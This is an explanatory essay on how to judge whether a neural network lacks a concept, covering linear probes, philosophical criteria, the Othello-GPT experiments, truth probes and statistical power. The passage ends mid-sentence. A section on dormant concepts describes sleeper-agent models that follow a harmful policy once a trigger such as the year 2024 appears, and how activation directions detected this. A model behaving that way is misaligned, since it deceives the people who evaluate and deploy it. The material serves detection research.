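# How to establish that a neural network does not represent a given concept

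## What it means for a network to lack a concept

Interpretability researchers often look for concepts inside a neural network, asking, for example, whether a language model has an internal marker for grammatical number or for the truth of a statement. The claim that a network does not represent a concept is harder to support, and it is also ambiguous. Someone who says that a network "has no concept of X" may mean that nothing inside it varies with X, that training never taught it X, that X makes no difference to its output, or that it would take a long time to learn X. In practice, one of these can be true when another is false, and a test that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

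Whether a network lacks a concept matters because a missing concept seems to limit which goals the network could have. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats a goal as an attitude towards a proposition and describes one standard view on which propositions consist of concepts. On that view, a goal about X requires a concept of X, so a network without the concept could not have the goal. Chalmers also allows for looser cases, such as a thermostat that aims at 70 degrees, so the inference from missing concept to missing goal is open to dispute. The inference also requires first establishing that the concept is missing.

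### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to settings called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list for the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are called its activations.

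To fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" correctly, a language model has to choose "waves", because the subject is "man", even though the plural "children" is closer to the gap. The sentence comes from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), which draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to define when part of a language model represents something. If a model reliably prefers "waves" to "wave", its activations presumably differ in some way between singular and plural subjects. But a layer may produce thousands of unlabelled numbers for each word.

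A probe is the usual way to look. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, then runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from those activations alone, while the model itself stays fixed. In its simplest common form, the linear probe, it computes

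P(plural | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each of them, b is a single learned number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The researcher then tries the probe on sentences that played no part in its training. If it does well there, subject number is decodable from that layer by a linear probe.

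*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a probe of this form to predict a language model's "True" or "False" answer from its activations just before it answers. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), people also increasingly use probes to monitor models for toxicity or deception. The same paper warns that a probe's score shows whether a network encodes a concept, but not how.

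The probe and the model are trained separately, on different data, and they need not share a task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech. The probe's training does not depend on whether the model uses the information that the probe picks up.

### What counts as representing

Machine learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation". By that definition, every network that computes anything is full of representations, so it is hard even to claim that one is absent. Philosophers require more of a representation, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea finds no strong consensus about its nature. He does find that many explanations share a core idea, that internal states stand in some exploitable relation to the world and interact to perform a task.

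Harding turns this core into three criteria. She applies them to the whole pattern of activations a network produces over a task's inputs, because the activations for a single input carry information only by contrast with those that other inputs would have produced.

Harding's criterion of *information* requires the activations to carry information about the property, measured as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). This is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activations h, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe gives a lower bound on it. Suppose half the test sentences have plural subjects, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits. Leaving sampling error aside, the remaining uncertainty is then at most 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. She therefore counts the criterion as met if someone can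 find a successful probe.

Saying that the activations carry no information about a concept therefore means that no successful probe exists, and one failed probe is far from enough to establish that. In the same example, a probe with a loss of 1 bit shows only that the activations carry at least zero bits, which is true of any activations.

*Use* requires that the network draw on the information to do its task. Harding's test is to reduce the information about the property in the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If removing information about grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the intervention has probably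 disturbed tense. A network that does not use the information may still have it in its activations.

The criterion of *misrepresentation* requires that the activations could encode the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has marked "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would alter the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether the model rates the sentence as more acceptable. A model that mislabels a noun as a verb in this way does represent parts of speech. Errors about X are therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the concept X, and may be evidence that the network has it.

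A state can carry information about a concept without meeting this last criterion, which requires that the state be able to misrepresent the concept. Suppose a state responds to nouns ending in "s". In English this matches the plural fairly well, but the state stays off for "children". If later layers use the state as a marker of number, it misrepresents "children". If they use it only as a marker of spelling, it is correct about the spelling and does not represent number. In the second case, saying that the network lacks the concept means that it tracks a correlate of the concept rather than the concept itself. Harding accepts that when two properties occur together closely enough in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

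Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the first of these criteria and rearranges the rest. On this account an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information, in the way that a traveller can navigate by a map, as opposed to mopping up spilled milk with it;
- doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
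- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Requiring robustness adds a way of lacking a concept that Harding's list does not single out. A system could give the right answers by look-up, like a multiplication table that runs from 1×1 to 12×12 and has no entry for 13×12. Denying that a system behaves robustly amounts to saying that it has stored some answers about X and cannot go beyond them. Denying the causal role is much the same as denying use in Harding's sense.

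Yetman drops misrepresentation as a criterion because whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain success or failure. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. Success depends on how the map is used as well as on its accuracy. This seems right about explanation, but it is less clear that it counts against the criterion, which only requires that error be possible. The driver's map meets that requirement because it is wrong about the side streets.

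Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a city map helps to explain how its owner gets between any two points. Harding's restriction is still useful for claims of absence, because a network that does not use subject number to classify sentiment might still use it to select verb forms.

A single failed condition in Yetman's or Harding's account is not enough to conclude outright that a network does not represent X, so it is better to name the condition that fails. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation. Harding says practitioners could treat her criteria as crudely necessary and sufficient, but she calls them building blocks.

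### Four claims of absence

Researchers have not always distinguished between different claims about what a network lacks. Belinkov quotes an early probing paper that concludes from a probe's failure that the property "is not encoded in the representation", then weakens this in a parenthesis to "not encoded in a useful way". These two claims need different evidence. The table separates four claims, using subject number as the example concept.

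| Claim | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | Probes of a stated kind, such as linear ones, cannot predict from the activations whether the subject is plural | A more flexible probe may succeed |
| Not learned | The same probes do no better on the trained network than on one with the same architecture and random weights | Probes may succeed on both |
| Not used | Changing the information about number does not change the network's behaviour | Probes may read number off almost perfectly |
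| Not quickly learnable | Further training brings number out no faster than in a network known to lack it | The network may learn it in the end |

Calling a concept "not decodable" means that it fails Harding's information criterion for the specified probes only. Harding cites an experiment in which researchers used linear probes to remove a property from a network's activations, but a nonlinear probe could still predict it afterwards. Calling the property "not decodable" would therefore have been correct for linear probes and wrong for the nonlinear one.

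A concept can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network did not learn it. Several studies that Belinkov reviews trained probes on networks with random weights and found that they could decode a good deal, because activations retain much of the input even without training. If a probe decodes subject number equally well before and after training, there is no sign that training put that information there. A concept that is not decodable cannot count as learned by the same probes, because if they do no better than chance on the trained network, they cannot do better there than on the untrained one. A network may still use a concept that is "not learned" in this sense, since training may leave the information exactly as available as it was while changing the later layers to use it.

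The clearest example of a property that is decodable but "not used" comes from an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, which Belinkov describes. They built training data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting network, even though the network had no reason to use it. Interventions also suggest that networks can leave decodable properties unused. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding out which concepts a network relies on, cites work in which removing a property from the activations often left the predictions unchanged. Unchanged predictions do not prove that the network was not using the property, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms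 of networks, points out that a network may behave the same after losing something it normally uses, because it holds the same information in several places or can reach the same output by another route.

"Not quickly learnable" corresponds to none of the philosophical criteria, which concern the network's current state. Probes might fail both on a network that was never trained on a concept and on one that learned it but had it suppressed by later training. A little additional training might restore the concept in the second network long before the first acquired it. Judging whether learning is slow requires comparison with a network that lacks the concept for a known reason, which can be made by filtering the training data. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces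 of words) for each, and were able to remove knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. They add that researchers seldom run such controlled experiments at realistic scale because of the cost.

### Active and stored concepts

All of this assumes that the researcher has given the network the right inputs. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a system is using at a given moment, from dormant ones, which it has but is not using. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dormant. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. The same applies to the concepts that make up those attitudes. A probe reads activations, so it can only find a concept that some test input has evoked.

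A concept can be missing from the input without being missing from the network. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows how a neuron can signal that something is absent. The neuron receives a negative connection from a neuron that detects the thing and a positive input from another source, so it activates only when the detector is inactive. A network that can signal the absence of a stop sign in this way must already have a detector for stop signs.

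A dormant concept is the more troublesome case for safety, and researchers have deliberately built one. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a sign that the year is 2024 instead of 2023, and then follows a harmful policy. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to detect this switch from the model's activations. They took pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, computed the difference between the average activations for the two answers, and scored new inputs along that direction. The exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a random triggered input outscores a random untriggered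 one).

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in activations so large that many directions would have detected it, so the direction need not correspond to a concept of danger. The case does show how much findings depend on the inputs. A researcher who tried only prompts from 2023 would have had no triggered activations to score and would have seen no harmful behaviour, even though the weights contained the policy. A claim that a concept is absent, if it rests on activations, therefore has to name the inputs as well as the probe. The claim extends beyond those inputs only as far as there is reason to think they would have evoked the concept if the network had it.

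## Choosing the concept, the labels and the place to look

Before training a probe, a researcher must choose a variable to stand for the concept, inputs that should evoke it, and a layer and word position to take activations from. A bad choice can hide a concept that the network represents, or make a concept look present when the network represents only something correlated with it. The clearest example of a false absence comes from a network trained on a board game, where linear probes went from nearly failing to nearly perfect after researchers changed the labels.

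### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 tiles to play on.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a legal next move in Othello from the list of moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations each. Its inputs are the names of tiles, such as "C4", and it never receives the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorised games do not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02%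 when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves.

A network that predicts legal moves this well presumably computes something like the board. Li and colleagues looked for it by training linear probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network seemed to have added very little. From these results alone, someone could have reported that Othello-GPT hardly represents the board.

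Li and colleagues then tried a probe with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways. Its error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the untrained network it never fell below 25.4%, so the probe's extra flexibility alone did not produce the improvement. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a new eight-layer network on random games and found the same contrast between the two sets of labels, so the result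 is not specific to one set of weights.

| Study | Labels | Probe | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 77–80% | 71–73% |
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | two-layer | 89–98% | 74–75% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 62–75% | 34–37% (labels not stated) |
| Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | linear | 91–99.6% | see above |
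| Hazineh and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 75–76% | not reported |
| Hazineh and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | linear | 91–99.5% | not reported |

The ranges run over the layers of each network.

### Why the colour labels failed

The colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and on whose turn it is. Write s = +1 if the disc is "mine" and s = −1 if it is "yours", and write t = +1 if black is about to move and t = −1 if white is. A disc is black when the two agree, so its colour is

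c = s × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, up to the choice of signs.

Suppose the activations contain s (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") along one direction and t (+1 on black's turn, −1 on white's turn) along another, with no direction for their product. A linear probe for "black" then computes a score of the form a·s + b·t + k. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn, with score a + b + k, and "yours" on white's turn, with score −a − b + k. A white disc scores a − b + k on white's turn and −a + b + k on black's turn. If the two cases are equally common for each colour, black and white discs both have an average score of k, whatever weights the probe learns.

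The probe therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than a fair coin. Its loss on a disc is log₂(1 + e^(−c × score)), which is a convex function of c × score, and c × score averages zero over the four cases. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so the average loss is at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A fair coin also has a loss of 1 bit, so training drives a and b to zero. A threshold set by hand could be more accurate, because a straight line can separate one of the four cases from the rest and get three of the four labels right, but minimizing cross-entropy does not produce that line.

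Emptiness is different. Li and colleagues point out that whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the input, since a tile fills up when a player names it and never empties again. A linear probe for black, white and empty can therefore get emptiness right and has to guess the colour. About 53% of tiles in their data are empty, so such a probe should score

0.53 + 0.47 × ½ ≈ 0.765

or roughly 76%. This is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found at all but the first layer they measured, and a little below the results of Li and colleagues. The four cases are probably not quite equally common in real positions. The player who has just moved has placed one disc and captured at least one more, so a disc is somewhat more likely to be "yours" than "mine", and the turn alone becomes a weak clue to colour.

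The linear result therefore showed only that Othello-GPT has no strong direction for "black". Concluding that it has no linear representation of the board also required assuming that a network would represent the board in the terms a spectator uses. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### Two untrained baselines that disagree

The two published baselines for linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT are far apart. Li and colleagues report the equivalent of 71% to 73% accuracy, and Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37%.

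The higher figure is easy to understand. An untrained network passes on much of its input, and a probe that recovers most of the information about which tiles are empty should score between 53%, the score for always answering "empty", and 76%. The lower figure is odd because it is close to one in three, the score for picking among three labels at random, and a probe that had learned only to answer "empty" would have easily beaten it. Nanda and colleagues do not comment on this or state which labels the baseline probe used, so the cause is unknown.

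The discrepancy between the baselines doesn't affect the conclusion about "mine", which a linear probe decodes from the trained network far better than either baseline would predict. It does affect the conclusion about "black". A score of 75% suggests that training made colour hardly more available to a linear probe if the baseline is 72%, but it looks like a large gain if the baseline is 35%. The baseline of Li and colleagues is more trustworthy because it is consistent with the arithmetic.

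### Whether the network represents "black"

Both groups also changed the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change accordingly. Li and colleagues took partly played games and adjusted the activations at the latest move, from the fourth layer upwards, so that their two-layer probe would decode a board with one tile altered. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted wrong and missing moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case with the intervention and 2.68 without it, because without it the network was still predicting moves for the original board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, averaging 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

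Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's "mine" direction for a tile to the activations at each layer. This turned the tile's disc from "yours" into "mine" and left 0.10 errors per case. Adding the "empty" direction instead removed the disc from the network's internal board and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when the activations were not changed.

These experiments are good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but they cannot show that it uses *colour*. At any point in a game the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" (or the reverse). The success of an intervention therefore cannot tell us which description the network uses.

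The network arguably does represent "black". A two-layer probe recovers the colours with 98.3% accuracy but fails on an untrained network, and this is enough to count as representation under Harding's information criterion.

The case for answering no rests on how the network seems to work. Hazineh and colleagues observe that the rules for a legal move mention only one's own discs and the opponent's, and that the network has to predict moves for both sides. The task therefore calls for the variable "mine". Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions, draw only on every second move, and so only on one player's moves as seen from the current turn. On this view, the network represents ownership and turn, and the two-layer probe multiplies them to get colour.

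If the question is what the network uses, the second answer has better support. It would still be weak evidence that the network could not have a goal about black discs, because the two-layer probe succeeded, which shows that the activations already contain everything needed to compute "black" in one nonlinear step.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that such questions may not always have an answer. They imagine a network that models gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural for the network, because the law of gravity uses squared distance.

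Later work with other networks has not resolved the matter. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, they compared the models with each other instead. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped and actual activations, where 100% means an identical direction. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%.

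It seems doubtful that the similarity between models is stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes gave, although Yuan and Søgaard regard it as such. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on random games were still illegal about 27% to 38% of the time. The published comparison also compares trained models only with each other, so some of the similarity may come from the moves that both models received as input. Even a perfect match between two models would not show whether both represent "black" or both represent "mine".

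### The layer, the position and the inputs

Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a word don't depend on the words that follow. In "The earth is round", a probe at "The" could not detect whether the statement is true, even if the network represents this at a later word. The activations at "round" are the earliest that could represent it. Researchers who probe for a property of a whole statement therefore usually use the activations at its last word.

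The choice of layer also matters. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads had combined information from earlier moves, and with 98.9% accuracy immediately afterwards. Colour takes more layers to decode, and the error rate of the two-layer probe falls from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, then rises to 4.6% at the eighth. A researcher who read only the first or last layer would have underestimated what the network represents in between.

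Testing only late layers can also wrongly suggest that a network does not use a concept. Hazineh and colleagues changed the board state represented in Othello-GPT at one layer at a time, and the predicted moves changed to match mostly when they intervened in the middle layers. Interventions at the last two layers had no effect, although linear probes were as accurate there as at any other layer. The researchers' explanation is that the network has already read the board from the middle layers by then. In a single-layer network, they could decode the board but found no sign that it influenced the moves, so that network may really not use it.

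Even at a good layer, the result depends on which positions are tested. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized probes did best on tiles that had been in their current state for a while, and worse on tiles that had just changed or had stayed the same for very long. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game. From around move 30, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough to find legal moves late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are playable. The network still used the board in these positions, since changing its board representation changed the moves it predicted (0.112 errors against 1.988). Testing probes only on endgames would therefore have understated how well the network represents the board.

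### Probes that succeed on the wrong concept

The opposite error is to conclude that a network represents a concept when the probe has only detected a correlate. This can easily happen with truth, because many things correlate with it. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and accuracy was fairly high. A probe that had only learned facts about cities should not have worked on animals.

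In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their 2024 paper, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the language model LLaMA 30b and got similarly good results. They then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements about scientific facts and companies, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They tested probes from three layers on each of the two negated sets, and accuracy was worse than chance in five of the six cases.

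Scores below chance are more informative than scores at chance. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated statement as false and get about half of them right. A probe that ignored the "doesn't" and tracked only whether the rest of the statement was true would get all of them wrong. The results suggest something at least partly like the second probe. Performance remained poor even after Levinstein and Herrmann made the training data more varied by adding the original versions of the statements they were testing and 550 negated statements on the other topic.

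They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires the two outputs to add up to 1 and to differ. The probes met these requirements well, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Any property that flips under negation fits the requirements, so a probe that only detected the word "not" would satisfy them perfectly unless the researcher first removed that difference from the activations.

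Probes for truth have another problem besides negation. A probe learns to predict the labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Among those statements, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "written in the style of Wikipedia". Better examples can rule out some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that nobody could rule out all of them without including statements too contentious to label. This shows only that these probes had not found a representation of truth, and LLaMA may still have one.

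In these experiments nobody knew whether the network represented the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, set up a case in which the network should not have represented it. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" or "never". Like Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, they trained a network only on examples with the same value of the concept. They then probed the network for negation, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees.

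When the negation and contradiction labels were unrelated, the probe scored about 50% on negation, as it should for an absent concept. Its accuracy rose with the correlation between the labels, because if they agree in 80% of examples, a probe that reads only contradiction will be right about negation 80% of the time. The claim that the network does not represent negation is an inference from how it was trained, and the underlying language model had surely encountered negation words before. But the 50% score on uncorrelated data supports the inference, at least for this kind of probe.

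Kumar and colleagues also prove that a correlate can contaminate a probe even when the concept is present and would suffice for perfect accuracy. Many classifiers learn the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. Suppose the activations contain a negation feature n and a contradiction feature d. Examples with negation lie at (n, d) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of n alone separates the two groups without error, with the nearest examples at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses n + d also makes no errors, but its nearest examples are at distance √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours the probe that mixes in contradiction, because the two features agree on the examples closest to the boundary, even though they disagree on others.

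### Checks before and after probing

Testing on new material helps only if the material can distinguish the concept from other explanations of the result. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics ruled out memorised facts, but the statements were still plain and affirmative, so the test could not rule out explanations based on style or negation. A better test set would use negations, paraphrases and unusual phrasing to keep or reverse each statement's truth while changing everything else. For grammatical number, the equivalent would be plurals without an "s".

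If the correlate has a name, the researcher can balance the data so that concept and correlate agree no more often than chance. Where that is impossible, Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at the minority group, the examples in which the usual pairing breaks. With 90% agreement, a probe that reads only the correlate scores 90% overall and 0% on the minority. They turn this into a spuriousness score,

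ψ = |1 − A / A*|

where A is the probe's accuracy on the minority group and A* is the accuracy there of a clean probe, trained on data in which the correlate never varies. A score of 0 means that the probe does as well as the clean one, and the probe in the example would score 1. Another option is to write pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and in nothing else, though for a concept like truth it is hard to be sure that nothing else has changed.

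Describing the concept in other frames of reference helps avoid wrongly concluding that it is absent. Positions can be absolute or relative to the speaker, and a quantity can appear as a difference, a ratio or a square. The network's task is a good guide to which frames to try, as the rules of Othello would have been for Othello-GPT. It also helps to look for changes in state. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which an inventory of the board would not have included. Removing this information from a disc altered the predicted moves.

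A researcher who suspects that a second variable reverses the labels can also split the data by that variable. On black's turns "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should decode "black" about as well as it decodes "mine". The same holds on white's turns, with the signs reversed. If probes succeed on both halves but a single probe fails on the full data, this would reveal the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it is, even if nobody had thought of "mine". The researcher still has to think of the right variable to split by, and the method misses encodings that are nonlinear for other reasons. Each probe also has only half the examples, which makes it more likely to fail for lack of data.

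## What a failed probe shows

Even with a sensible choice of labels, layer and word position, a probe may do no better than guessing. We would expect this if the activations carried no information about the concept, but also if the probe had too few training examples or poor regularisation (the constraints that keep a probe from fitting noise), if many labels were wrong, or if the test set was too small to detect accuracy modestly better than guessing.

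Yetman considers the failure of a single probe "poor evidence" of absence, because a large network may use information that a small probe cannot, just as an adult may follow scavenger hunt clues that a child cannot. Yetman recommends trying many probes, and regards the failure of all of them as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is missing. Drawing on Belinkov's survey, Braun (2026) is more cautious in *Excess Separability*, a paper on using probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions. Braun treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. Belinkov also notes that researchers have barely studied how the size and composition of probing datasets affect the results.

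These views conflict less than they seem to, because Yetman is judging a whole set of failures and Braun a single one. But many failures can be little more evidence than one if they share a cause. Linear probes did badly on the colour labels at every layer of Othello-GPT, always for the same reason. A failure is stronger evidence that a concept is absent if the test would rarely fail when the concept was present. Statisticians call the probability that a test detects a real effect its power. When the effect is a concept in a network, this is the test's sensitivity.

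Yetman points out that failures are in one way easier to interpret than successes. A successful probe may have detected only a correlate of the concept, but a failed probe is evidence that the network represents neither the concept nor any correlate that would have predicted the labels.

### Too little data, wrong labels and small test sets

Suppose a network encodes a concept along a single direction. Its activations are m plus noise when the concept applies and −m plus noise when it does not, where m is a fixed d-dimensional vector. The noise is normally distributed, with variance 1 in every dimension, and is independent between dimensions. The best linear probe measures activations along m, and its accuracy is Φ(|m|), where |m| is the length of m and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For |m| = 1, the accuracy is 84%.

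A real probe has to estimate m from n labelled examples. The simplest method reverses the sign of the activations in the second class and averages over all the examples. The average equals m plus an error with variance 1/n in each dimension. Each error is small, but there are d of them, so their combined squared length is about d/n. The estimate therefore has a length of about √(|m|² + d/n), of which only |m| points in the right direction, and the probe's accuracy is about

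Φ( |m|² / √(|m|² + d/n) )

With |m| = 1 and d = 4,096, the probe scores 56% after 100 training examples, 63% after 500 and 83% after 50,000, although the encoding is the same in all three cases. A researcher who stopped at 100 examples could easily report that the network barely represented the concept.

The width of the layer matters as much as the number of examples. In a layer of 512 activations, like those of Othello-GPT, a probe trained on 500 examples would score 76% instead of 63%. If a researcher probes a small and a large model with the same modest dataset, the large model may seem to lack a concept that both encode equally well.

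Regularisation can make up for some of the missing data. If the researcher could reduce the 4,096 activations to 100 dimensions that keep all of m, 500 examples would be enough for 82%. The usual method keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, which can discard the concept if it accounts for little of the variation. With too little regularisation and fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the network represents the concept.

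Wrong labels in either the training or the test data lower a probe's measured accuracy. If 20% of the training labels are wrong at random, the average shrinks to 0.6m while the noise stays the same, so 500 examples are only as useful as 180 correctly labelled ones. The probe's true accuracy drops from 63% to 58%. If 20% of the test labels are also wrong at random, the researcher will measure only 55%.

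The test set may be too small to detect such a small success. With 200 test examples, a probe must get about 113 right to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level. A probe with a true accuracy of 56% gets 112 right on average, so it will fall short about half the time. With 1,000 test examples, it would reach significance about 98% of the time.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how quickly the number of test examples needed grows as the effect shrinks. They added random noise to numerical representations of sentences and measured how many test examples it takes to detect the noise from a probe's results on verb tense. For noise with a variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough for an 80% chance of detection (a power of 0.8). For a variance of 0.03, they needed up to 16,384. Common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples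 to more than 100,000.

Zhu and colleagues also derive training-set sizes from a theorem in learning theory. For 4,096 activations, they calculate that about 40,000 examples will almost certainly bring a linear probe within 5 points of the best one. The calculation appears to contain a mistake. It depends on the number of different probes that a computer can store, which for 4,097 weights of 32 bits each is 2^(32 × 4,097), but they use 2^32 × 4,097. With the correct number, the theorem requires about 73 million examples. The theorem is loose, though, and probes can need far fewer examples than that. In the example above, 40,000 would bring a probe within about one point of the best score. Their figure may therefore be a reasonable rule of thumb, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

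### Ruling out an effect that matters

Medical statisticians have long dealt with drug trials that find no significant benefit. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) quotes Altman and Bland's maxim, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and Harrell's summary of a trial that was too small, "The money was spent." The guide recommends deciding before the trial what the smallest important benefit would be, then comparing the confidence interval with that value.

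The same procedure works for probes, and statisticians call it equivalence testing. The researcher first names the smallest accuracy that would matter, say 55%. After the test, the researcher computes an upper bound on the probe's true accuracy:

upper bound = p + 1.645 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the observed accuracy and N is the number of test examples. The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that the true accuracy will exceed it in only about 5% of such experiments. If a probe gets 51% of 1,000 test examples right, the bound is 53.6%, which rules out an accuracy of 55%. If it gets 51% of 200 right, the bound is 56.8%, and 55% remains possible. Neither result is significantly better than chance, so a report that said only "not significant" would hide the difference.

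Zhu and colleagues take this shortcut when comparing a linear probe with a slightly more complex one at detecting swapped words. They could not distinguish the two probes' results even with about 16,400 test examples, and concluded that the comparison "collapses", meaning that there is no difference to find. The average gap was about 1.3 points. Whether that counts as no difference depends on how large a gap would matter, which a significance test does not determine.

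Another common way to report what a null result could have missed is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a test would find 80% of the time. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover when their tools fail silently, reports minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 percentage points for its control experiments, and so warns that its null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". This warning may be too cautious, because once the data have been collected, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects they rule out. In one experiment with a minimum detectable effect of 17 points, the observed difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to 5.3 points. The interval is probably narrower than the minimum detectable effect would suggest because it accounts for both conditions using the same tasks.

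An upper bound on a probe's accuracy is still a bound on that probe, trained on that many examples. It does not directly limit what the activations contain. The formula from the example gives an idea of the gap:

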